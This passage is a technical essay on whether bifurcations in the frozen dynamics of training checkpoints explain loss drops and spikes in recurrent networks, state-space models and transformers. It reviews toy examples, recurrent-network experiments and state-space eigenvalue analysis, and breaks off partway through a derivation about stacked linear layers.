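# Testing bifurcation explanations of loss jumps with checkpoint measurements in state-space models and transformers

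## What does it mean to say that a bifurcation caused a loss jump?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. At each step, an optimiser computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. The loss mostly declines smoothly, but occasionally it drops abruptly after a long flat stretch, or shoots up and then usually comes back down. Both are loss jumps, which are changes that are abrupt compared with the surrounding part of the run.

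One proposed explanation for loss jumps comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of rules applied repeatedly to a changing state. A bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour such a rule produces, which occurs at a particular value of a smoothly varying parameter. For example, a resting state may disappear or an oscillation may start. Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state along, are dynamical systems in the strict sense. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proved for one class of these networks that certain bifurcations send the loss gradient to infinity or to zero. Whether anything similar explains the jumps in transformers and state-space models, the designs behind current language models, is an open question. Researchers can investigate it using checkpoints,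 the copies of the weights saved during a training run, provided the claim is clear enough to test.

### A network with one number for a state

The smallest network that shows the idea has a hidden state (the quantity it carries from one step to the next) consisting of a single number, h. Its update rule is

h′ = tanh(wh),

where the prime marks the next step, w is the network's only weight, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero.

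A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself. Zero is always a fixed point. Whether the network stays near it depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. For a one-number state, the Jacobian is just a slope, which is w(1 − h²) at a fixed point h and therefore w at zero. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point are called the fixed point's multipliers. Zero has only one multiplier, w, so each step multiplies a small displacement from zero by w. After twenty steps, 12% of the displacement remains if w = 0.9, and 82% remains if w = 0.99. If w is greater than 1, the displacement grows.

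The state eventually stops growing because tanh flattens out. At w = 1.25 it settles at 0.71 or −0.71, depending on its initial sign, and the multiplier at each of these fixed points is 0.62, so both are stable. One resting state has become two, with an unstable point between them. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, and it allows the network to store a bit. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) uses this neuron as its test case. The sign of the state records which of two things happened, and later inputs below a certain size cannot flip it however long they continue, whereas any such record fades when w is below 1.

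In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) built the same switch into a larger recurrent cell. Their networks had to report the first number of a sequence after 300 steps of noise. The error was about 0.001 with the switch and 0.67 with a standard gated cell; guessing gives an error of 1. On a task like this, the loss should fall once training produces such a switch.

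With a constant input v, the rule becomes h′ = tanh(wh + v). *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) shows that this rule has one fixed point when w is between 0 and 1, and one, two or three, depending on v, when w is larger. It has two at a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable fixed point merge before both disappear. For example, with w = 1.5 and v = −0.20, a network that starts with h near 1 settles at 0.65. At v = −0.21 that fixed point is gone, and the only one left is at −0.92. In the pitchfork, by contrast, the new fixed points emerge from zero and have only reached ±0.17 at w = 1.01. Every bifurcation abruptly changes the network's qualitative behavior, but only some abruptly change its state by a large amount, and the loss depends on the size of that change.

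Even the saddle-node bifurcation can have little immediate effect on the loss. Just past the merger, the state still moves slowly through the region where the two fixed points used to be, known as a ghost. At v = −0.21 the state takes around eighty steps to pass through it, so a loss computed on sequences of twenty tokens would barely change.

A network with a larger state has many multipliers, some of which may be complex. A fixed point is stable while all of them lie inside the unit circle, meaning their absolute values are below 1. As a single parameter varies, stability can change in only a few standard ways. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) lists five, each with a normal form, the simplest update rule that shows it. In each normal form, the parameter is μ and the bifurcation happens at μ = 0.

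| Bifurcation | Normal form | Multiplier at μ = 0 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | h′ = h + μ − h² | +1 | A stable and an unstable fixed point appear together |
| Transcritical | h′ = (1 + μ)h − h² | +1 | Two fixed points meet and exchange stability |
| Pitchfork | h′ = (1 + μ)h − h³ | +1 | A fixed point loses stability and two stable ones appear beside it |
| Flip, or period doubling | h′ = −(1 + μ)h + h³ | −1 | The state starts to alternate between two values |
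| Neimark–Sacker | A two-number state that rotates and grows by a factor 1 + μ | A complex pair on the unit circle | The state starts to circle the old fixed point |

The tanh neuron also has a flip bifurcation, at w = −1. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) describes a model of a whole population of neurons that loses stability in the same two ways. Strengthening the average connection produces a pitchfork, and making it sufficiently negative produces an oscillation.

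### State-space models and transformers

A state-space model also reads a sequence token by token and carries a state of fixed size. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the state update of the Mamba-2 layer, a common design, as h′ = αh + γBx, where x is the layer's input at the current token. The output is a weighted sum of the entries of h′. The layer computes α, γ, B and the output weights afresh from each token. α always lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly earlier inputs fade from the state. The update has no tanh, so for given inputs it is linear in h. A full model stacks many such layers with nonlinear operations between them, and several recent large models combine these layers with transformer layers.

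A transformer holds a vector for every token so far, rather than a state of fixed size, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention uses the vectors of earlier tokens to compute an update, which the layer adds to the token's own vector. During generation, the model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the cache grows with each new token. Nothing here corresponds directly to the h of the tanh neuron, so anyone who describes a bifurcation in a transformer has to say which rule they are iterating.

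### Four maps that could bifurcate

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a language model as three nested maps, over layers, training steps and generated tokens. Reading a training text is a different process from generating a new one, so it can be counted as a fourth.

The teacher-forced map is the state update when every input token comes from the data. Training computes its loss this way, so a bifurcation in this map can affect the loss curve most directly.

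The closed-loop map is the update when the model's own output becomes its next input. Its behaviour can change without a visible change in training loss, because training on fixed text never runs this loop. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, includes a case that looks like this. Partway through a late training stage of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores on MMLU-Pro (a test of general knowledge and reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics) fell by about 28 and 15 points, without a loss spike, and recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The cause may be more ordinary than a bifurcation, such as a temporary change in how the model formats its answers, but the case shows that test performance can change for a while without a matching change in training loss.

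The depth map carries a token's vector from one layer to the next. It runs for 6 to about 100 steps, and each step has its own weights, so "long-run behaviour" has no literal meaning. Farid therefore replaces notions such as attractors with finite-time versions. A claim about bifurcation in depth has to be restated in those finite-time terms before anyone can test it.

The fourth map is the optimiser's update, θ′ = θ − ηg, where θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature λ, a displacement u from the bottom obeys u′ = (1 − ηλ)u. The multiplier 1 − ηλ falls below −1 when λ exceeds 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the weights swing back and forth by growing amounts along any direction with curvature above 20. In the regime called the edge of stability, training keeps the curvature close to this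 2/η threshold.

The mathematics is the same as in the tanh neuron, but the claim is different. In the optimiser's map, the weights are the state and the learning rate η is a parameter, whereas in the state dynamics the weights are the parameters and the learning rate does not appear. Halving η at a given step can therefore remove an instability in the optimiser's map without changing what the model computes from a text. This instability can also occur in a network with no recurrent state. *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing batch sizes during training, describes an example that does not involve hidden states. When the batch grows, the learning rate grows with it, but the running average that the Adam optimiser uses to scale its steps still reflects the older gradients. For a few steps the effective step size exceeds the stability threshold, and the loss spikes.

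A bifurcation of the state dynamics may steepen the loss so much that the optimiser crosses its own stability threshold, and the resulting instability produces the visible spike. Evidence of that instability would not show whether the state dynamics had bifurcated.

### Checkpoints as frozen systems

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) describes a conceptual difficulty with speaking of bifurcations during training. A network that is learning is one large dynamical system whose state includes the weights. The parameters of that system, such as the learning rate, stay constant, and a system with constant parameters has no bifurcations.

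They get around this by using separate time variables for learning and neural activity. They stop training at time t, freeze the weights, switch off the training input, and let the neurons evolve in the second time variable. This frozen network is an ordinary dynamical system with fixed points and multipliers, and freezing it at a slightly later t gives a slightly different system. Because training traces a single path through weight space, the position along that path can serve as the bifurcation parameter. In their 81-neuron network, the frozen system has a single resting state until t = 6.5, when a pitchfork bifurcation produces two. Saddle-node bifurcations at about t = 22.9 and t = 35.9 add more.

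A language model's weights do not change while it reads a sequence, so holding a checkpoint's weights constant involves no approximation within one forward pass. Real text, however, changes at every token, and a fixed point exists only under a constant input, which the analyst has to choose. In the tanh neuron, the choice of v can decide whether there is one fixed point or three. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that a constant input can count as another parameter. Two checkpoints are then comparable only at the same input.

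The spacing of checkpoints sets a harder limit on what can be detected. The weights of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which has 375 billion parameters, were saved every 250 steps, but half of the loss spikes in the first phase of its training lasted four steps or fewer. A change in the state dynamics that began and ended within such a spike would not show up in the saved checkpoints. Detecting it would require saving more often or rerunning training from the last checkpoint before the spike.

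### Drops and spikes

A bifurcation would have to work differently in a loss drop, where the network suddenly learns, than in a spike, where it suddenly fails. After a drop the loss stays low, so the structure that lowered it should persist in later checkpoints, as the tanh neuron's two stable states do at w = 1.5. A spike that recovers in a few steps is harder to explain by a bifurcation. Either the network crossed the bifurcation and came back, or it crossed once, which disrupted the weights, and ordinary training then corrected them. The fixed points after recovery would differ between these two cases.

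Spikes vary so much that it would be surprising if one mechanism caused them all. *K2-Horizon* flags a spike wherever the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. This rule detects only rises, so a study of drops needs its own detector. In the large model's first phase, the rule finds 83 episodes in the history that led to the final weights, and 184 more on branches that the engineers abandoned by going back to a checkpoint. One episode lasted a single step, with a loss of 1.07 against a background of 0.89. Another took the loss from 0.9 to 5.4, kept it above 2 for 151 steps, and ended only with a return to an earlier checkpoint. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower kind, called time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently.

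The total loss can also hide a jump. In a small recurrent network that Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained on two tasks at once, the loss on one task fell abruptly near a bifurcation while the loss on the other rose.

### The causal claim in four parts

"A bifurcation caused this jump" bundles together four statements, and a run can bear out some of them and fail the rest.

For a bifurcation to have caused a loss jump, the network's dynamics must change qualitatively. A measurable difference between two checkpoints is not enough. Between w = 1.25 and w = 1.5, for example, the resting states of the tanh neuron move from ±0.71 to ±0.86, but nothing bifurcates. The evidence must also come from the frozen dynamics, not from the loss. Essex and colleagues rightly criticize an earlier study of learning networks for defining a bifurcation as a sudden change in the loss. Under that definition the two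 always coincide, so calling the jump a bifurcation doesn't explain it.

The change must also coincide with the jump, but coincidence is weak evidence if bifurcations are common. The three bifurcation times given above for the 81-neuron network all fall within the first 36 of its 6,000 units of training time. If a language model went through bifurcations at anything like that rate, almost any jump would have one nearby, and we could tell whether the match meant anything only by comparing it with stretches of the same run that had no jump. Location also matters, because in Hazelden and Shea-Brown's analysis a bifurcation has less influence on learning the further it lies from the states that the training data produce.

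A bifurcation can coincide with a loss jump without changing the network enough to produce it. The change could act through the outputs, as when the saddle-node sends the resting state from 0.65 to −0.92, or through the gradients. The tanh neuron shows the effect on gradients. If it starts from a very small state h₀, its state after T steps is roughly wᵀh₀, and the derivative of that state with respect to w is roughly Twᵀ⁻¹h₀. For T = 100, the derivative is about 0.003h₀ at w = 0.9 and 100h₀ at w = 1. Hazelden and Shea-Brown derive the same growth in proportion to T for bifurcations at a multiplier of +1, provided the parameter keeps pushing the state.

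However, whether a large gradient causes a loss jump depends on the step the optimiser takes and how that step changes the loss. Engineers commonly clip gradients, scaling down any whose overall size exceeds a limit (1.0 in the *K2-Horizon* run), and Adam then rescales them.

Finally, the jump must not happen without the bifurcation. Chen and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for a cause unrelated to state dynamics. In their small transformers, the output scores of the final layer kept growing before each late spike, so the growth was an obvious candidate cause. They changed only the numerical precision of that layer. The run failed earliest at the lowest precision, failed later at mixed precision, and stayed stable at full 32-bit precision, although the scores grew there too. The growth therefore did no harm without the rounding error, and a study that had only observed growth before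 the spikes would have wrongly named it as a sufficient cause.

Replays supply weaker evidence of the same type. The large *K2-Horizon* run spiked near step 199,540. Six restarts from a nearby checkpoint got that far, and five of them spiked again within a few steps of one another, while a restart from about 3,500 steps earlier passed the same point without spiking. Something in the nearby checkpoint mattered, but the checkpoint holds both the weights and the optimiser's running averages, and the replays do not separate their effects.

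Eisenmann and colleagues prove that generalised teacher forcing, a method for training recurrent networks, rules out certain types of bifurcation. This comes closer to the intervention needed to test the hypothesis. Lowering the learning rate would not be a substitute, because it also makes the optimiser's update map more stable.

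## What has been shown in recurrent networks, and with which measurements?

Eisenmann and colleagues trace the idea that bifurcations disrupt training to Kenji Doya, who pointed out in 1992 that a saddle-node bifurcation can occur in a network with a single S-shaped unit while training adjusts one of its parameters. The output then changes abruptly, and the loss can jump with it. If the target lies between the old output and the new one, training may also be unable to reach it. In the tanh neuron with w = 1.5, for instance, no value of the input v makes the state settle at 0, because the stable resting state jumps from 0.65 to −0.92. In 2013 Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio connected bifurcations with cliffs in the loss, where a small change in the weights changes the loss steeply. Both contributions concern whether a bifurcation can change a network's outputs or gradients enough to produce a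 jump.

Bifurcations may also be necessary for learning. Essex and colleagues cite a 1988 proposal that a network with only one attractor (a state or cycle that nearby states approach) must go through bifurcations before it can store several memories. We would expect drops in the loss from this proposal, rather than the spikes and stalled runs we would expect from Doya's argument. Later experiments have found examples of both.

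### Where gradients are large in a one-unit network

In *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, Rehmer and Kroll note that Doya did not locate the bifurcations in parameter space, and that Pascanu and colleagues showed the large gradients only by example. They therefore mapped both the bifurcations and the gradients for the tanh neuron with a bias b and no input, h′ = tanh(wh + b). For values of w and b between −2 and 2, they found the fixed point numerically, computed its multiplier, and calculated how strongly the state responds to a small change in w or b. The response is large along the bifurcation boundaries and small elsewhere.

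They also ran plain gradient descent from w = 1.02, just past the bifurcation at w = 1, on a problem whose best weight was about 0.53. The large gradient moved the parameters into a flat region, and they took many steps to return. This is direct evidence that a bifurcation can disrupt a training run. However, the map covers only the gradient of the state, which affects the gradient of the loss only where the loss depends on the affected part of the state.

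Rehmer and Kroll checked a grid of about 24 million two-unit networks, with every parameter between −1.6 and 1.6. About 40% of them lay outside the region where a single resting state attracts every starting point. A training run that starts on one side of a bifurcation boundary must cross it to reach an optimum on the other, so ordinary training may involve many bifurcations.

A forget gate, the part of a gated network that controls how much of the old state is kept at each step, moves some of these boundaries. With a gate value z between 0 and 1, the update becomes h′ = zh + (1 − z)tanh(wh + b). At b = 0, the flip bifurcation moves from w = −1 to w = −(1 + z)/(1 − z), which is about −6 for a gate bias of 1 and −16 for a gate bias of 2, both common initial values. Rehmer and Kroll suggest that this shift is why gated networks train more easily. However, the gate does not move the other bifurcation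 at b = 0, which stays at w = 1.

### Two theorems for a piecewise-linear network

Eisenmann and colleagues proved their results for the piecewise-linear recurrent network,

h′ = Ah + W max(h, 0) + b.

Here h contains one number for each of the M units. The diagonal matrix A contains each unit's effect on itself, W contains the connections between different units, b is a constant bias, and max(h, 0) replaces negative entries with zero. Each unit is either on or off, which gives 2ᴹ patterns. The rule is linear as long as the pattern stays the same, so its fixed points can be found exactly by solving linear equations.

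One theorem concerns the degenerate transcritical bifurcation, in which a fixed point or cycle goes to infinity as one of its multipliers approaches +1. For example, a single unit that stays active follows the rule h′ = ah + b and has a fixed point at b/(1 − a). With b = 1, the fixed point is 10 at a = 0.9 and 100 at a = 0.99, and there is none at a = 1. The derivative of the fixed point with respect to a is b/(1 − a)², which rises from 100 at a = 0.9 to 10,000 at a = 0.99. The tanh neuron cannot bifurcate in this way because its state never exceeds 1.

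The general proof follows the same reasoning. A change in a parameter θ shifts the fixed point h* directly, and the shift then feeds back through the Jacobian J. Adding the two effects gives

∂h*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ × (direct effect of θ),

where I is the identity matrix. As a multiplier approaches +1, the matrix I − J approaches one that has no inverse, and the derivative grows without bound. For a cycle, J is the product of the Jacobians around it. Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that the gradient of the loss tends to infinity.

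The theorem assumes that the network has a stable fixed point or cycle before the bifurcation, that the state starts inside its basin of attraction (the set of states that end up there), and that the state has had unlimited time to settle. Real training sequences are finite, so the third assumption fails. If the one-unit network starts from zero with a = b = 1, the derivative of its state with respect to a after T steps is T(T − 1)/2, which is 190 for twenty steps and 4,950 for a hundred. The loss therefore has a steep but finite slope at the bifurcation, provided the loss depends on the direction in which the state is moving away.

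The other theorem concerns the border-collision bifurcation, in which a fixed point or a point of a cycle reaches the border where a unit switches on or off. The fixed point or cycle either changes its behaviour as it crosses, or meets another fixed point or cycle there and both disappear. Under the same three assumptions, Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that the loss gradient goes to zero. They argue that a weight affects the next state in proportion to the activity it multiplies, and a unit on the border has zero activity.

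The theorem covers the entries of A and W and the bias, but this proof treats only the entries of A and W. In the one-unit example, the fixed point is on the border when b = 0. Its derivative with respect to a is then zero, but its derivative with respect to b is 1/(1 − a), which is nonzero. The zero factor also comes only from the unit on the border, so the proof does not show that the gradient vanishes for weights that carry other units' activity.

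Eisenmann and colleagues attribute loss jumps to the fixed point losing stability as it crosses the border, which makes gradients explode immediately afterwards and the loss steep there. A vanishing gradient alone does not make the loss jump. They also show that a flip bifurcation of a stable fixed point in this network coincides with a border collision of a two-step cycle, so the same theorem applies to it.

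They argue that both results also hold when the network receives inputs. However, the proofs use a long-time limit, which has no obvious counterpart when the network receives a new token at every step.

### Finding every fixed point and cycle

To look for bifurcations in trained networks, Eisenmann and colleagues wrote a search algorithm called SCYFI, for "Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points". It works as follows:

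1. Choose a cycle length k, starting with k = 1, which means a fixed point.
2. For each of the k points, guess at random which units are on.
3. Solve for the k points. The guess makes every update linear, so this takes only linear algebra.
4. Compare the signs of the solution with the guess. If they agree, and the solution does not just repeat a cycle already on the list, record it.
5. If they disagree, take the signs of the solution as the next guess and go back to step 3. After a set number of failures, start again from a new random guess.

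For example, suppose a single unit is on when its state h is positive, and follows h′ = 0.5h + 1 when it is off and h′ = −0.5h + 1 when it is on. Guessing "off" gives a fixed point at h = 2, which is positive, so the guess was wrong. Guessing "on" gives h = 0.67, which is consistent with the unit being on.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian around each cycle determine its stability. Comparing search results at neighbouring parameter values, or at successive training steps, then reveals bifurcations. Eisenmann and colleagues also calculated the bifurcation boundaries by hand for cycles of two and three steps in two-unit networks, and the search results matched these calculations.

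A cycle of length k in a network of M units allows about 2ᴹᵏ patterns, too many to try them all in larger problems. SCYFI needed to try far fewer. In two-unit networks, the number it tried grew roughly linearly with the length of the cycle. In larger networks with a known, planted fixed point, the number typically grew with about the square of the number of units.

The search gives exact results but may not find every cycle. With 20 units, it would take about 4.8 million random starts to have a 99% chance of beginning from any given pattern. A shorter search may miss a cycle at one training step and find it at the next, which would look like a bifurcation. Repeating the search with new random starts before and after a suspected bifurcation would guard against this.

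### Loss jumps in training runs

Eisenmann and colleagues first applied the method to a toy problem. They trained a network to reproduce a 16-step cycle and let only two of its parameters change, so they could plot the loss and its gradient across the plane of those parameters and draw the bifurcation curves on top. The curves ran along the steep edges of the loss. In two training runs from different starting points, the loss jumped and the gradient grew suddenly as soon as the parameters crossed a curve.

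This is unusually good evidence because the map shows the loss on both sides of each curve, including at points the training runs never visited, so the height of the step does not depend on the path the optimiser took. The evidence is limited by its setting, which has only two parameters. Real training can move in directions that such a map leaves out.

A more realistic run used recordings of the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The network had 6 latent states (the numbers it carries from step to step), 20 hidden units and 272 parameters, and was trained to reproduce the neuron's spiking. The training loss showed several steep jumps. Eisenmann and colleagues examined one of them with SCYFI and found a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Shortly before the bifurcation, the network produced voltage traces much like the real ones, but at the bifurcation its state diverged towards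 minus infinity. The jump was therefore a spike in the loss, in which the network lost something it had learned.

Here the bifurcation clearly changed the output enough to account for the loss. Other runs had other types of bifurcation. A network with nine latent states, trained on a simulated neuron, had a loss jump at a border collision, where its behaviour changed from a fixed point to a cycle. In a five-state network trained on a two-step cycle, a flip and a border collision occurred together at a loss jump.

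These examples show that loss jumps can coincide with several kinds of bifurcation. They can't be used to estimate how often bifurcations happen without a jump, because the researchers chose which stretches of training to examine by looking for jumps. The tasks also made bifurcations more likely to affect the loss. The networks had to generate a time series largely from their own state, so a change in long-run behaviour soon appeared as error. Long-run behaviour has less influence on a language model's loss, because language models are trained with teacher forcing.

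### Training with the bifurcation removed

During training, generalised teacher forcing replaces the network's state h before each update with the mixture

(1 − α)h + αh̄,

where h̄ is a state inferred from the data and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. This multiplies every state Jacobian in the training calculation by 1 − α. Let r be the sum of the norms of A and W, a measure of how much they can stretch the state. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that if r is at most 1, any α strictly between 0 and 1 prevents a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. If r is larger, α must exceed 1 − 1/r. For r = 2, for example, α must be above 0.5. The proof works by keeping all the relevant multipliers inside the unit circle, so that none can reach +1.

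In their example, a ten-state network learned a two-dimensional cycle, once with α = 0 and once with α = 0.1. The run with α = 0 had several sharp loss jumps associated with bifurcations, even though it used gradient clipping. The loss in the run with α = 0.1 was smooth and reached a much lower value.

The intervention changed more than the bifurcations, so it doesn't establish that removing them removed the jumps. Multiplying each Jacobian by 0.9 shrinks a gradient contribution that passes back through fifty steps to 0.5% of its former size, regardless of what made it large. The correction also keeps the state close to the data. Either effect could smooth the loss even if bifurcations didn't cause the jumps. The result with clipping is only weak evidence against the gradient explanation, because clipping doesn't change the direction of a step, while shrinking the Jacobians can.

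The theorem may not cover this run, since α = 0.1 is enough only if r is below about 1.11. Of 361 trained networks of this type that the researchers examined, more than 95% had matrix norms between 1 and 3. Generalised teacher forcing also changes only the map used during training, not the network that remains when the forcing is switched off, so a checkpoint analysed without forcing could still show the bifurcation.

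Eisenmann and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, pushing a network across a bifurcation. Their "look-ahead" procedure checked whether a step ten times the usual size would take the network away from a stable fixed point, and took the step if so. They present results from six runs as a proof of concept that this may speed up learning. Attributing any speedup to the bifurcation would require a comparison with equally large steps that did not cross one.

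### Following fixed points and eigenvalues through training

The clearest evidence on timing comes from networks that had to keep track of time with no indication of it in the input. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 32 tanh units on random sequences of two symbols, a and b. The correct answer to b was always the same, but the answer to a depended on whether the current step fell in the "day" or the "night" of a ten-step cycle. The networks learned the answer to b quickly. Their accuracy on a stayed close to chance for at least half of training on average, then rose rapidly from below 65% to above 90%.

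At every training step, the researchers held the input constant at each symbol in turn, searched numerically for the fixed point, and recorded the absolute value of its largest multiplier. Both fixed points were stable at first. As training went on, the state began to spiral more and more slowly towards the fixed point for *a*. When a complex pair of multipliers crossed the unit circle, the oscillation became permanent, as in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, and the network could use it to keep time. Averaged over 15 runs, accuracy on *a* passed 75% when the largest multiplier's absolute value was close to 1.

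Tracking the fixed points throughout also showed that both remained stable for most of the plateau, which makes the match in timing more informative than one found by examining only the jump. The match does not show that the exact crossing mattered, though. An oscillation with a multiplier of 0.99 still has 55% of its initial amplitude after the 60 steps of a training sequence, so it might have worked almost as well as a permanent one. Consistent with this, accuracy rose at a larger multiplier when the researchers lengthened the sequences to 180 steps, over which the same oscillation would shrink to 16%.

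The choice of input also mattered. The fixed point for b usually bifurcated later, after accuracy on a had begun to rise. Someone who followed only that fixed point might have concluded that the learning caused the bifurcation.

In another task, the correct answer depended on how long ago the last meaningful symbol had arrived. A second stable fixed point appeared under the blank input, on average at training step 89 of about 452, just as the plateau ended. But accuracy then rose slowly, because the network still had to learn to count to the right number. A bifurcation can therefore make learning possible without producing a sudden improvement.

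Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied networks that had to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those produced by hidden Markov models. These models are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. In all six networks analysed closely, the loss fell in two stages. Around the second fall, the stable fixed point became unstable and complex eigenvalues appeared. Afterwards, the noise drove the network's state around closed orbits.

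This case suggests that the structure behind a loss drop does not always persist. Without noise, the trained networks settled at a single fixed point, just as they had early in training. Comparing noise-free fixed points at only an early and a late checkpoint could therefore miss the unstable period between them. When Torre and colleagues silenced a few "kick neurons" in the trained networks, the state stopped moving between regions of the orbit and the associated eigenvalues disappeared. This shows that the orbits need these neurons to work, but it does not test whether the loss would have fallen without the instability.

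Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?*, found long plateaus followed by rapid learning in several short-term memory tasks, and identified bifurcations as the link between the two phases. Essex and colleagues criticise the study for detecting bifurcations from the loss, which would make its evidence on timing circular. They add that it defines a bifurcation as a qualitative change in the arrangement of slow points, which can include ghosts as well as true fixed points.

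Haputhanthri and colleagues also tried a more informative intervention, adding a training rule that encourages the network to form attractors that can hold a memory. Training became faster, and networks that started in a chaotic regime could learn efficiently. This fits the idea that forming attractors ends the plateau, although the added rule may help memory tasks in other ways.

Essex and colleagues dated bifurcations most precisely, but the Hopfield network they studied has no loss to compare the dates with. It learns by Hebb's rule, which adjusts each connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Besides the early bifurcations already described, Essex and colleagues dated later ones that destroyed and created attractors, which are the network's potential memories. Two attractors met saddle points and vanished between t = 508.9 and t = 509.0, and two new ones appeared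 between t = 522.3 and t = 522.4.

They also studied a three-neuron version with only three distinct weights, for which they could draw the entire bifurcation surface. The weights crossed this surface at about t = 48, crossed back at about t = 52, and crossed again at about t = 79, so the network gained a pair of attractors, lost them and gained them again. Learning can therefore carry a network back across a bifurcation it has just passed, as one explanation of short loss spikes requires.

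The studies differ in which parts of the causal claim they tested:

| Study | Qualitative change | Coincides with jump | Large enough to cause it | Jump absent without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehmer and Kroll | Yes | One run started near a boundary | Yes, for gradients of the state | Not tested |
| Eisenmann and colleagues, two-parameter run | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the loss map | Not tested |
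| Eisenmann and colleagues, cortical neuron | Yes | Yes, for the jump examined | Yes, the output diverged | Not tested |
| Eisenmann and colleagues, teacher forcing | Proof for one type | Yes, in the run without it | Not isolated | Partly; other effects changed too |
| DelMastro and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with accuracy | Partly; the new orbit keeps time | Not tested |
| Torre and colleagues | Yes, temporarily | Yes | Partly; the orbits produce the output | Not tested during learning |
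| Haputhanthri and colleagues | Disputed | Possibly circular | Not isolated | Partly; attractors encouraged |
| Essex and colleagues | Yes | No loss to compare | No loss to compare | Not tested |

### Bifurcations without a jump

The main contrary result comes from *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2020). According to Essex and colleagues, the study used networks of up to 200 units and found that the number or type of attractors could change from one epoch to the next. That is evidence of qualitative change, but Eisenmann and colleagues report that the study did not find a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance.

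The weight this result deserves depends on how thoroughly Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a connection between bifurcations and the loss. DelMastro and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, writing that Ribeiro and colleagues observed a bifurcation similar to their own but did not report a connection with the loss. Not reporting a connection is much weaker evidence against one than searching and finding none. Even if they did search and found none, the result counts against the claim that bifurcations generally cause loss jumps, but leaves open whether bifurcations cause some jumps.

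## Can the transition eigenvalues of a state-space model reveal a bifurcation?

The recurrent networks in these experiments all apply a nonlinear function to their state, which allows fixed points to fold, split or multiply. A typical state-space layer updates its state without such a function. Its behaviour depends on its transition eigenvalues, the eigenvalues of the matrix that carries the hidden state from one token to the next. These are easy to measure, because in some models they can be obtained directly from the saved weights. In most current designs, though, they cannot move outside the unit circle, so tracking them through training will not reveal a bifurcation. It can still reveal changes in how long the model retains information, and such changes can shift the loss abruptly without a bifurcation.

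### What a linear update permits

Take a layer with the update h′ = Ah + Bu, where u is a constant input and the weights determine the matrices A and B. A fixed point must satisfy h = Ah + Bu, which gives

h* = (I − A)⁻¹Bu.

Unless an eigenvalue of A equals 1, I − A is invertible and the layer has exactly one fixed point, h*. The state Jacobian is A everywhere, so the transition eigenvalues are also the multipliers of the fixed point. If they all lie inside the unit circle, the state approaches h* from any starting point.

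A linear layer cannot have two isolated fixed points or a cycle that attracts nearby states. The normal forms of the standard bifurcations use a term such as h² or h³ to create a new fixed point or to stop the state from growing. A linear update has no such term, so it can only lose stability, and nothing replaces the old fixed point. As an eigenvalue approaches 1, the fixed point usually moves to infinity, as in the degenerate transcritical bifurcation of the one-unit network above. When an eigenvalue reaches −1, the state alternates between two values that depend on where it started, and when an eigenvalue is outside the unit circle, the state diverges.

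When a layer computes A and B from the token, as Mamba-2 does, repeating the same token still keeps A and B constant, so the same reasoning applies to each token separately.

### From one layer to a stack

Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, found that the nonlinear functions between layers can provide much of the benefit that people had expected from a nonlinear recurrence. When they removed the tanh from the state update of a six-layer network, accuracy on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, rose from 43.9% to 50.4%. The following derivation shows that, although these functions can make up for a linear recurrence, they do not bring bifurcations back. The derivation is based on the layer equations and is not supported by an experiment.

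Write h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the states of three layers, from the bottom up. Each layer's new state depends linearly on its own old state. Everything else that enters the layer comes from the current token and from the layers below, through nonlinear functions that act on one position at a time. The Jacobian of all the new states with respect to all the old ones therefore has this form:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
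|---|---|---|---|
| h₁′ | A₁ | 0 | 0 |
| h₂′ | ∗ | A₂ | 0 |
| h₃′ | ∗ | ∗ | A₃ |

The starred blocks contain all the nonlinear functions, including any influence of the lower layers on A₂ and A₃. The blocks above the diagonal are zero because no layer receives input from the layers above it. The matrix is therefore block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks and do not depend on the starred blocks.

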